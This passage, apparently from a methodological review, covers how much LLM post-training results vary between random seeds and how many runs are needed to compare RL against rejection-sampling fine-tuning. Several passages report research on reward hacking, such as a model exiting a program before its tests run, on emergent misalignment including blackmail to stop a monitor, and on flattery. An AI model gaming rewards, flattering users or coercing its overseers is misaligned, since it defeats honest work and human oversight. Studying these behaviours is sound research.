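Raoof and colleagues also tested one of the three models twice. Its scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks. Much of the apparent difference between runs on any single benchmark is therefore evaluation noise. The three models were 4.3 points apart on a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified but only 1.5 points apart on all 500 tasks.

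In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) repeated their code-writing runs with three seeds at two model sizes. Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. They attribute the difference to smaller models being more sensitive to initialization. But the two models also had different supervised training, and the larger one had more RL steps in total.

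Repeated runs are rare because they take a lot of compute. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs in these experiments took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues used up to 16,000 GPU-hours for each run that compared design choices, and 100,000 for their longest run.

*DAGent* (2026), which introduces a method for training research agents, reports three seeds for each of six RL-trained variants of Qwen3-8B. Two of the variants use the DAGent framework, one trained with GRPO and the other with a modified version called DAGRPO. Their standard deviations stayed below 1.6 points on all three benchmarks. The paper calls the gains robust because no single seed reversed the order of the two algorithms. But if the algorithms were equally good, DAGRPO would win with all three seeds one time in eight. Repeating the comparison on three benchmarks adds less evidence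 than it seems to, because all three test the same trained models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the last step of RFT, can vary just as much. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites work by Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and found that the results differed substantially. *Tulu 3* also reports that SFT results varied noticeably with the seed, and its team kept the best run at each model size.

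The largest spread in accuracy comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They then withdrew five conclusions they had already written down about training data and recipes, all based on differences smaller than this spread.

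| Source | Model and method | Runs | Metric | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1B, PPO | 4 | Win rate against human summaries | Two runs failed (below 20%) |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8B, ScaleRL | 3 | Fitted ceiling of the math pass rate | ±2 points |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8B, RLOO | 3 near-replicates | Average over agent benchmarks | SD 0.8 (core), 1.0 (set-aside) |
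| Zheng and colleagues | 32B, GRPO variant | 3 per reward | Pass@1 on code problems | SD 0.2–0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B, GRPO variant | 3 per reward | Pass@1 on code problems | SD about 0.7–1.0 |
| *DAGent* | 8B, GRPO and DAGRPO | 3 each | Accuracy on research tasks | SD below 1.6 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 4B, GRPO (writes a prompt) | 3 | F1 of a fixed model's answers | SD 0.5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35B, SFT | 3 | Accuracy on Greek reasoning | SD 4.4 |

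Spreads are in percentage points, and SD is standard deviation. The rows can't be used to rank RL against supervised fine-tuning because their models, tasks and tests differ. Chaudhry's experiment is more useful for that comparison because it has three seeds each for GRPO and RFT on the same problems.

Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their estimate of 4.4 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With ten runs, the upper end falls to 1.8 times the estimate.

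By this rule, the 0.8-point spread that Raoof and colleagues measured could reflect a true standard deviation of up to 5 points. They argue that their RL gain of about 5 points on the core benchmarks is unlikely to be noise because it is much larger than the spread between runs. They are probably right, since the other RL spreads in the table are small, but their three runs are too few to rule out noise on their own.

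A standard deviation can also hide how the scores are distributed. Two of the Greek models scored almost the same and the third scored nearly 8 points lower, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as an occasional failure rather than even scatter around an average. The PPO runs at 1 billion parameters also split into successes and failures. In such cases, a list of individual scores is more informative than an average with an error bar.

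### Whether behavior varies more than accuracy

Most of these runs rewarded correct answers and were tested on accuracy. The claim that RL makes a model more "directed" is about behavior that may not affect the reward. In the toy example of two equally rewarded themes, runs with the same reward ended up with different habits, so we might expect behavior to vary more than accuracy.

The most direct evidence comes from Mendi and Bent's *Why2Speak* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to follow a group conversation, reason about it, and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. One reward was given only for correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the model's full reasoning led to a different decision than a shortened version did, to encourage decisions that depend on the reasoning.

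To measure that dependence, they cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how many decisions changed. They then repeated the test with neutral filler text in place of the reasoning. In the starting model, 27.7% of decisions changed with half the reasoning and 40.3% with filler. The difference of 12.6 points, which they call the dependence gap, shows how far the content of the first half kept decisions in place. After RL, the gap in percentage points was:

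| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| With the bonus for dependence | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

With the first reward, the gap changes sign between seeds. Each result is statistically significant on its own, with a p-value of 0.0015 for the run at −7.0 and below 0.000001 for the run at +11.0, but each is strong evidence about only a single model. A laboratory that had run only the second seed would have reported that half the reasoning disturbs decisions more than filler does, and one that had run only the third would have reported the opposite.

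The two rewards are also hard to tell apart. The average gap is 8.4 points with the bonus and 2.9 without it, and the standard error of the difference is 5.4. A laboratory that trained one model per reward could have drawn any of nine pairs of runs. The bonus leads in six of them, trails in two and ties in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing rewards must count runs rather than test examples.

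The gap varied less between runs when the reward targeted it, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 9.1 when it didn't. This fits the idea that runs differ most in behavior the reward doesn't target. But the evidence is weak, because there were only three runs per reward and a test for unequal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.13.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes an even larger spread in agents that operate a graphical interface. Five agents trained with the same update but different seeds made the intended click on held-out screens at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. The untrained agent never made it. All five trained agents recognized almost perfectly when a task was finished. An earlier draft relied on one run that made the click in 0 of 14 trials and treated this as a limit of the method. Even if each rate came from only 14 trials, evaluation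 noise would have a standard deviation of at most 0.13, far less than the spread between seeds.

The paper also warns that when runs vary this much, the sign of a typical improvement measured from a single run is close to random. Its own data are less extreme, since four of the five agents clearly improved on the untrained one. In that case, a single run would usually have shown the direction of the effect but not its size.

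The Greek models are a partial counterexample. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the same three seeds, but every model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The share of answers missing the requested final line varied much more, at 10%, 41% and 3%. The model with the most missing lines also had the lowest accuracy, so some of the spread in accuracy may come from formatting. In a later experiment, RL reduced the share of missing lines in a released model from 24% to 2.5%. A reward that clearly favors one format might therefore also make runs more alike, but confirming that would take several RL seeds.

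Zheng and colleagues' code experiment seems at first to show a sharp contrast between accuracy and behavior. For 32-billion-parameter models whose reward required programs to pass every test, pass@1 varied by 0.2 points between seeds. The share of hard problems on which the program gave a wrong answer or crashed varied by 3.3. But one figure comes from the whole benchmark and the other from its hard problems. (One caption assigns both to the hard problems, but the shares would then add up to well over 100%.)

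On the hard problems, the share of programs that ran out of time or memory varied by only 0.9 points. All shares add up to 100%, so the combined share of the remaining programs, which were either correct or unreadable, must have varied by at least 2.4 points. Restricting the test to hard problems therefore explains much of the contrast.

In the same experiment, changing the reward affected behavior far more than changing the seed did. When the reward ignored large test inputs, 17.3% of programs for hard problems exceeded the time or memory limit, compared with 8.7% when the reward included all tests. The standard deviations between seeds were 1.3 and 0.9 points, respectively, so the difference was more than nine standard errors.

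Behavior does not always vary more than accuracy between runs, and the spread of one measure does not establish the spread of another. A laboratory that wants to compare how often RL and RFT models flatter users has to measure how much flattery varies from run to run, because a small spread in math scores would not show that flattery is equally stable.

### How unstable RLHF is

Researchers disagree about how serious instability is in RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (2023), by Rui Zheng, Shihan Dou and colleagues, describes PPO as hard to train reliably. In what they call "pattern collapse", the policy over-optimizes the reward model and its answers become strongly biased toward a narrow pattern. The reward can keep rising as this happens, so they recommend watching the KL divergence and the answers' length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model.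 Their remedy, PPO-max, combines several stabilizing techniques, and they consider the most important to be limits on how far the policy can move.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't need many of PPO's components. PPO's value model and limits on updates come from tasks where the policy starts with random weights, gradients are noisy, and one bad update can ruin a run. An RLHF policy starts from a pretrained and fine-tuned model that already gives most of the probability to a few sensible next tokens, so they consider high gradient variance a minor practical concern in RLHF.

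Their experiments support this. Using the actual reward instead of the value model's estimate gave the best results, despite the higher variance. Simpler algorithms without a value model, including RLOO, also outperformed PPO.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ahmadian and colleagues discuss noise in individual updates, while pattern collapse concerns the policy those updates eventually produce. A policy trained with perfectly accurate gradients would still collapse if the reward model scored the collapsed answers highest. The two failed 1-billion-parameter PPO runs fit this explanation, since they scored better than the other runs on the objective they were optimizing.

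A strong starting model should also reduce the spread between runs, as long as it produces good answers often enough for every run to sample them. The small spreads in the RL rows of the table are consistent with this. The argument is weaker for rare behavior, which some runs will sample early and others won't, even if the model is good at everything else.

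## How many runs are needed to detect a difference

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between runs and on how small a difference the laboratory wants to detect. Suppose each arm has $n$ runs, and the measured scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both arms. This $\sigma$ includes evaluation noise as well as run-to-run variation. Each arm's average then has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ and a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

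A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference when the averages are more than $z_\alpha = 1.96$ standard errors apart. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would miss it. For a power of 80%, the true difference must lie another $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls that far below its mean 20% of the time. The smallest difference $\delta$ that the experiment can reliably detect is therefore

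$$\delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per arm:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for variance in both arms. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A power of 90% raises $z_\beta$ to 1.28 and requires about a third more runs. Before training anything, the laboratory should set $\delta$ to the smallest difference that would matter to it. The gap between the first two runs is a poor choice for $\delta$ because it may be mostly noise.

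The formula applies when $\sigma$ is known. Laboratories usually estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs, so they have to replace 1.96 with a larger threshold from the t-distribution to allow for errors in the estimate. The threshold is 2.10 with ten runs per arm and 2.78 with three. This adds about one run per arm, or slightly more when the formula gives fewer than five.

Detecting the difference in the earlier example of 12% against 8% takes 10 runs per arm, or 12 if the laboratory tests each run on only 500 answers. With one run per arm, any statistically significant measured gap would be at least twice the true size.

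### Verma's 16, 44 and 99 runs

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about RL on a small budget, Verma (2026) applies the formula with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. Because papers usually report one seed or three, Verma concludes that most small RL gains in the literature are based on too few runs by this calculation.

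The table compares those figures with the ones for a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is near the top of the range for most of the RL accuracy scores in the last section.

| Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, with t correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 16 | 17 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 44 | 45 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 99 | 100 |
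| 1.5 points | 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 points | 3 points | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 points | 2 points | 9 | 10 |
| 1.5 points | 1 point | 36 | 37 |

To detect a 3-point difference, the laboratory needs either six or 45 runs per arm, depending on which standard deviation is right. One of the code-writing models in the last section took about 11,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, two arms of 45 runs would take about a million GPU-hours.

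Verma describes the 5-point standard deviation as the spread between independent training runs and warns that no other kind of standard deviation supports a claim about the number of seeds. But the chapter doesn't name the experiment that produced the figure.

The same chapter gives a second example, in which a model trained with 4-bit weights needs about 7 seeds and a 16-bit model needs 56. The formula gives those numbers if the standard deviations are 2.9 and 8.5 points and the difference is 4.5 points. An appendix lists these two standard deviations for 32-billion-parameter models on AIME-24, a set of 30 competition math problems, with four seeds each. It also lists a standard deviation of 4.1 points for the base model, which had no RL training. That spread can't come from differences between RL training runs, so the four seeds were probably repeated tests of the same model.

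If so, the second example uses evaluation noise where the formula needs the spread between runs. The 5-point figure may have the same source, since the eight standard deviations in the appendix average 5.5 points, but Verma doesn't say so. On 30 problems, random variation in the sampled answers alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 9 points. The contrast between 4-bit and 16-bit training is also weak evidence, because four tests of each model give a p-value of about 0.11 for a difference in spread.

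The arithmetic behind 16, 44 and 99 is correct for any measure that varies by 5 points between runs. Some measures vary by about that much or more. The Greek reasoning models varied by 4.4 points in accuracy, and the dependence gap in *Why2Speak* varied by 9.1 points under one of its rewards. But for average accuracy after a stable RL recipe, 5 points looks too high.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

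A laboratory with no earlier measurements can estimate $\sigma$ by training a few models first. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, illustrate this with two variants of DDPG, an RL algorithm for simulated robots. Five pilot runs of each variant averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If those figures were exact, five runs per arm would miss a difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 19% of the time. They trained ten of each and found a significant difference.

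Their miss rates are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test with ten runs per arm would miss the difference about 31% of the time, and would need 13 runs per arm to reach 80% power. Comparisons of RL with RFT should normally use the two-sided test, since either method could turn out worse.

A small pilot also tends to underestimate the spread. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is about 6% too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In one case Colas and colleagues calculate, a 40% error would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per arm when the experiment needs 17. They recommend doing at least 20 pilot runs and then planning more runs than the formula gives.

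Twenty pilot runs are practical for a simulated robot but rarely for a language model. Three are nearly useless for planning, because a standard deviation of 1.5 points estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere between 0.8 and 9.4. Detecting a 3-point difference could therefore take anywhere from three to about 155 runs per arm. A precaution that needs fewer than twenty pilot runs is to plan with a deliberately high value of $\sigma$. If scores are roughly normal, multiplying the estimate from five runs by 1.56 gives a value above the true standard deviation in 80% of pilots. The comparison then requires about 2.4 times as many runs as it would with the unadjusted estimate.

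### Unequal spreads and unequal costs

RL and RFT may not vary equally, since only RL trains on samples from its own latest weights. The usual two-sample t-test assumes equal variances. Welch's t-test does not, and Colas and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms. It uses each arm's own standard deviation:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{n_1^2(n_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{n_2^2(n_2-1)}}$$

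Here $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom, which determines the threshold. When most of the noise comes from one arm, $\nu$ falls toward that arm's number of runs minus one, because the other arm adds little information about the uncertainty.

The two rewards in *Why2Speak*, for example, have very different spreads. Welch's test on their dependence gaps gives $t = 1.0$ with 2.3 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for the equal-variance test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +27 points, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

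Unequal spreads also affect how a laboratory should divide its runs. For a fixed total number, the difference is most precise when each arm's share is proportional to its standard deviation. If a run costs $c_1$ in one arm and $c_2$ in the other, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1}}$$

Suppose RL scores vary by 3 points between runs and RFT scores by 1, an RL run costs four times as much as an RFT run, and the laboratory wants to detect a 3-point difference. Before the t correction, it has these options:

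| Division of runs | RL runs | RFT runs | Cost, in RFT runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 11 | 4 | 48 |
| Adjusted for cost | 9 | 7 | 43 |

The best split of runs between RL and RFT costs only 4% less than an equal split, because RL's larger spread favors more RL runs while its higher cost per run favors fewer. The standard deviations are also uncertain before the experiment, so an equal split is a sensible default. An unequal split makes more sense when the methods vary about equally and one is far cheaper to run. In that case, if an RL run costs 16 times as much as an RFT run, training four times as many RFT models as RL models reduces the total cost by about a quarter for the same precision.

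### When pairing runs helps

Papers often run both methods with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and compare them seed by seed. Pairing helps only if the two runs in a pair tend to be good or bad together. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average difference across $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

In some fields, a shared seed creates that correlation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for computer engineering researchers, compares two ways of scheduling jobs on a simulated computer. The seed determines which jobs arrive and when, so two schedulers run with the same seed receive the same jobs. An unusually heavy load slows both, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that variation.

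RL and RFT programs use their random numbers for different purposes. Seed 2 might fix the order of prompts and the first sampled tokens in the RL run, but the order of fine-tuning examples in the RFT run. There is no reason to expect both runs with seed 2 to do unusually well, so $\rho$ is close to zero and pairing doesn't reduce the variance. Pairing also makes the confidence interval about 20% wider, because five pairs leave 4 degrees of freedom, compared with 8 for two separate arms of five.

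Pairing helps when the two runs in a pair share something that affects both scores, such as a reward model, an SFT checkpoint or a random sample of prompts. Suppose the laboratory trains a new reward model for each pair. Differences between reward models move both scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and all other variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes seven pairs, compared with 16 runs per method if every run has its own reward model. Pairing saves fewer runs if one method exploits each reward model's errors more than the other does.

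The same reasoning applies to hardware and software. Krishnamachari advises researchers to group trials that share a possible disturbance, run every method within each group, and randomize the order. For RL and RFT, this means training both arms during the same weeks on the same cluster and software versions. Verma describes a possible effect of software version in speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small component draft tokens for the main model to accept or reject. After a move to a later version of the inference software, the acceptance figure for the same model and drafting component fell from about 0.283 to 0.0005, though the version may not be the only cause because the original settings could not be fully recovered. If a laboratory trained all its RL models before such a change and all its RFT models after it, running more seeds would not reveal the problem.

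### What three, four or five runs can show

With very few runs, a t-test depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to confirm it. An exact permutation test doesn't need that assumption. If the method makes no difference to the score, the labels "RL" and "RFT" are interchangeable, so the test tries every way of assigning them to the observed scores. The p-value is the share of assignments in which the averages differ by at least as much as they actually did.

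With three RL runs and three RFT runs, there are 20 ways to assign the six scores to the two methods. Even if every RL score is above every RFT score, the reverse assignment is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value from a permutation test is at least 2/20, or 0.10. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs per method (70 assignments) and to 0.008 with five (252 assignments).

With three runs per arm, this test can therefore never give a significant result at the 5% level, however far apart the methods are. The same limit applies to exact rank tests such as Mann–Whitney, which Krishnamachari prefers when researchers haven't checked that scores are normal. Krishnamachari suggests a practical minimum of ten seeds and a comfortable number of 30, and the limit no longer matters at those sizes. With three runs per arm, only a test that assumes a distribution can give a small p-value. Such a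 test can still be useful if earlier work supports the assumption. For example, if scores are known to be close to normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a t-test with three runs per arm has 86% power to detect a 5-point difference.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a comparison of this size in two ways. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this in RL can become misaligned in unrelated situations. To test whether they could prevent this misalignment, Jose and Stastny first fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. They then used GRPO to train it on coding problems that it could solve only by cheating.

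The documents did not prevent the misalignment. The misaligned behavior score, an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs that started from the fine-tuned model and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs that started from the original model.

The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main figure come from evaluation samples pooled across all runs in a condition. This is called pseudoreplication, because it treats many measurements of a few models as if they came from many models. They acknowledge that such bars can understate the variation between runs, and in an appendix they repeat the comparison with one score per run. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways. The two groups' scores don't overlap, so the actual division is the most extreme, and the permutation test gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. When they leave out one of the ten measures,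 a test of whether the model resorts to blackmail to stop a monitoring system, two of the 126 divisions are at least as extreme, and the p-value is 0.016.

The main result therefore holds under the stricter analysis. The appendix gives 0.008 as the smallest possible p-value with four or five runs per condition, but the minimum is 0.029 when both conditions have four runs, as in comparisons between two groups of models that both received the synthetic documents. The four runs also appear to start from a single fine-tuned model, so they measure how much RL varies from that model, but not how much the result would change with a new set of documents or another round of fine-tuning.

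The run-level error bars in the appendix are bootstrap intervals, which are unreliable with so few runs. To calculate one, a researcher repeatedly draws $n$ scores at random from the $n$ observed, allowing repeats, and records how much their average varies. Five scores represent the underlying distribution poorly, and the resulting 95% interval for the average is more than a third narrower than the t-interval. Krishnamachari considers bootstrap intervals too narrow with fewer than eight runs and prefers the t-interval if its assumptions are reasonable.

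Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups and tested for a difference, so every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs and suggest a stricter threshold than 0.05 for Welch's test. Earlier in the paper, Welch's test gave a false positive, with a p-value of 0.031, when comparing five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same program.

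*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) is more favorable to the bootstrap, but for a different kind of experiment, benchmarks with many tasks and only a few runs on each. It recommends pooling the scores from all tasks and reporting their interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. It also recommends estimating the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples runs separately within each task.

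On the benchmarks that paper covers, researchers normally train a separate agent for every task, so each score comes from a different run, but a language model's scores on 20 benchmarks all come from one run. If that run went badly, many of the scores may be low together, and resampling them separately would make the interval too narrow. The laboratory should calculate one summary score for each trained model and compare those.

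The interquartile mean has another drawback for safety research. With four runs of one model, it discards the best and the worst, so if one run becomes misaligned, the average excludes the run that matters most. That may be acceptable when measuring a method's typical performance, as long as the individual scores appear beside the average.

Testing several behaviors increases the number of runs needed. A laboratory that compares RL and RFT on five behaviors has up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent and each uses the 5% level. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. At the resulting 1% level per behavior, the formula requires about 50% more runs. A permutation test with four runs per arm can never reach that level, and one with five can reach it only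 if the two groups of scores do not overlap. Choosing one main behavior in advance, as Krishnamachari advises, removes most of the need for extra runs.

### Failures that appear in only some runs

Averages are a poor summary when most runs succeed and a few fail completely. The laboratory can then classify each run as failed or not, by a rule it set beforehand, and compare the counts. Krishnamachari recommends Fisher's exact test when the counts are too small for the usual chi-squared test. Fisher's test holds the total number of failures fixed and calculates how likely a split this uneven between the arms would be if the method made no difference.

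Two of Huang and colleagues' four PPO runs at the smallest model size failed, and none of their eight runs at larger sizes failed in the same way. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09 for this difference, so the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

If RFT never fails, RL has to fail at least four times for the difference to be significant with five runs per arm. With 10 or 20 runs per arm, five RL failures are enough. If RL fails in a quarter of runs and RFT in none, the laboratory would need about 30 runs per arm to detect the difference with 80% power. If RL fails in only a tenth of runs, the number rises to nearly 80 per arm.

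Zero failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of this is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the approximation holds for about 20 runs or more.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rates up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
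| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Here $n$ is the number of trained models, not test answers. Even if three RL models never flatter a user in a million answers, more than half of the models trained this way could still flatter users.

Classifying runs discards information, so it makes sense only when the scores form separate groups. If flattery rates vary smoothly from 5% to 15%, calling everything above 10% a failure is less precise than comparing average rates. It also lets a researcher choose a threshold that happens to separate the arms.

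### Counting crashed runs

Some runs never produce a final model worth testing, and whether they count depends on why they failed. A power cut or disk failure has nothing to do with the training method, so the laboratory can resume the run from its last checkpoint or restart it with the same seed. If the weights become invalid numbers or the policy collapses onto one answer, the method caused the failure, and the run stays in the comparison.

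Suppose ten RL runs and ten RFT runs start from a model that scores 40%. Three RL runs collapse and the other seven average 60%, while the RFT runs average 58%. If the laboratory drops the collapsed runs, RL leads by 2 points. If it instead scores each collapsed run at 40%, on the assumption that a developer would discard that model and keep the starting one, RL averages 54% and trails by 4 points. Replacing the collapsed runs with new seeds amounts to dropping them. Both comparisons are worth reporting, along with the number of runs started and the number that collapsed.

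The laboratory has to set its rule for declaring a collapse before training, because a run can look collapsed while the model is still learning. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose reward and loss were exactly zero in about 70% of steps. The team had already drafted a decision to stop the run when they noticed that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, so the model was still learning. Verma now recommends stopping for collapse only when three signs appear together: the model's output has become much less random, rewards barely differ between its answers, and scores on held-out problems have stopped improving. The laboratory has to apply the same rule to both arms.

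Researchers can also drop runs less visibly by sorting them according to something that happened during training. Jose and Stastny plot misalignment separately for runs that learned to hack and runs that did not, which suits their question of whether learning to hack leads to misalignment. In a comparison of training methods, the same sorting would hide part of the effect if one method produced more hacking runs than the other. Their models, for example, learned to hack faster and more reliably after training on the synthetic documents.

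In behavioral tests, the laboratory also has to count collapsed models separately, or a method could appear safer because more of its runs failed. A collapsed model gets a low score on an accuracy test, which counts against its method. But a model that writes strings of words without spaces would get a perfect score on a test for flattery, because it would never flatter anyone.

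## How many runs are needed to claim that RL made no difference

The claim that a failure "would appear under rejection sampling too" can mean either that RFT is able to produce the failure or that RFT produces it about as often as RL does. One RFT model with the failure can show that RFT is able to produce it. Supporting the claim that the two methods differ little or not at all in how often they produce it usually takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of the same size.

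### Showing that RFT can produce the failure

Suppose the starting model flatters users in 5 of 500 answers and one RFT model does so in 20 of 500. The gap is about three standard errors, so RFT very probably raised the rate in this model. More test answers would strengthen the evidence, because the claim is about one trained model. The result would be much weaker evidence without the starting model's rate, since the RFT model could have inherited the flattery.

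The laboratory has to decide beforehand what counts as the same failure. An RFT model that steered every answer to birthday parties would have a failure comparable to the wedding model's, but it would score zero on a count of weddings. If the laboratory trains ten RFT models and picks the worst, it should test that model again on new prompts, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually too high.

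If a few RFT runs don't show the failure, RFT might still produce it in other runs. Finding it in one of 20 RFT runs shows that RFT can produce it, but RL might still make it more frequent, for example by causing it in half of its runs.

### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant test does not show that two methods fail equally often, though people tend to cite one as evidence. If scores vary by 3 points between runs and RL is truly 4 points worse, a t-test with three runs per method will miss the difference about three times in four. The mistake is common in other fields too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result.

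No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero. It can show that the difference is smaller than a margin $\delta$ chosen in advance. Drug researchers developed equivalence tests for this purpose, to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The simplest version consists of two one-sided tests. After fixing the margin, the laboratory trains the runs, reduces each to one score, and calculates the difference $D$ between the two averages and its standard error $SE$. It then computes

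$$t_- = \frac{D+\delta}{SE}, \qquad t_+ = \frac{D-\delta}{SE}$$

A large positive $t_-$ is evidence that the true difference is above $-\delta$, and a large negative $t_+$ is evidence that it is below $+\delta$. The laboratory may claim equivalence only if both tests are significant at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A 90% interval is enough to keep the risk of a false claim at or below 5%, because the true difference can't be both below $-\delta$ and above $+\delta$. Krishnamachari's tutorial uses a 95% interval, which is stricter.

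Suppose eight RL runs average 11.0% and eight RFT runs average 10.2%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each arm and an equivalence margin of 3 points. The difference is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.0, and the 90% interval runs from −1.0 to +2.6. This interval lies within the margin, so the laboratory can claim equivalence (p = 0.02). The same data would not support that claim with a margin of 2 points.

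Applying an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test to the same data gives four possible outcomes. The examples below come from *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026), which uses a margin of 1 percentage point of accuracy. RTE and MNLI are language-understanding tests, and Adam and SGD are two optimizers for training a network.

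| Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval inside the margin? | Conclusion | Example, with 90% interval in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Different | Two learning rates on RTE: 7.4 to 12.3 |
| No | Yes | Equivalent | Adam and SGD on images: −0.80 to +0.77 |
| Yes | Yes | Both: a real but negligible difference | Two learning rates on MNLI: 0.28 to 0.52 |
| No | No | Undecided | Shorter and longer pretraining on RTE: −1.3 to +9.4 |

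Two settings can be "different" even if the difference between them doesn't exceed the margin. On another test, the two learning rates differed by 0.67 to 1.01 points, so there was a difference, but it could be inside or outside the margin. To claim that a difference matters, a laboratory needs an interval that lies entirely beyond the margin, like the one for the learning rates on RTE. Riesthuis and Cribbie review this approach, called minimum-effect testing, in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*

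Two arms can also be equivalent because neither training method did much. If the RL and RFT models barely differ from their shared starting checkpoint, their failure rates will be nearly the same, and the equivalence test will pass. A report of the test should therefore include the starting model's score.

### The number of runs

Assume that the true difference is zero. The test succeeds if the estimate falls at least 1.645 standard errors inside both ends of the margin. For a power of 80%, it may miss on each side 10% of the time, which requires another 1.28 standard errors of room. The margin must therefore be 2.93 standard errors wide on each side of zero, and since the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, the number of runs per arm is

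$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 17.1\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation and the margin are both 5 points, the formula for equivalence gives 18 runs per arm. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per arm by the formula for differences. Using Krishnamachari's 95% interval would raise the number for equivalence to 22.

The most favorable assumption is that there is no true difference. If the methods differ slightly, the estimate tends to be closer to one end of the margin and crosses it more often.

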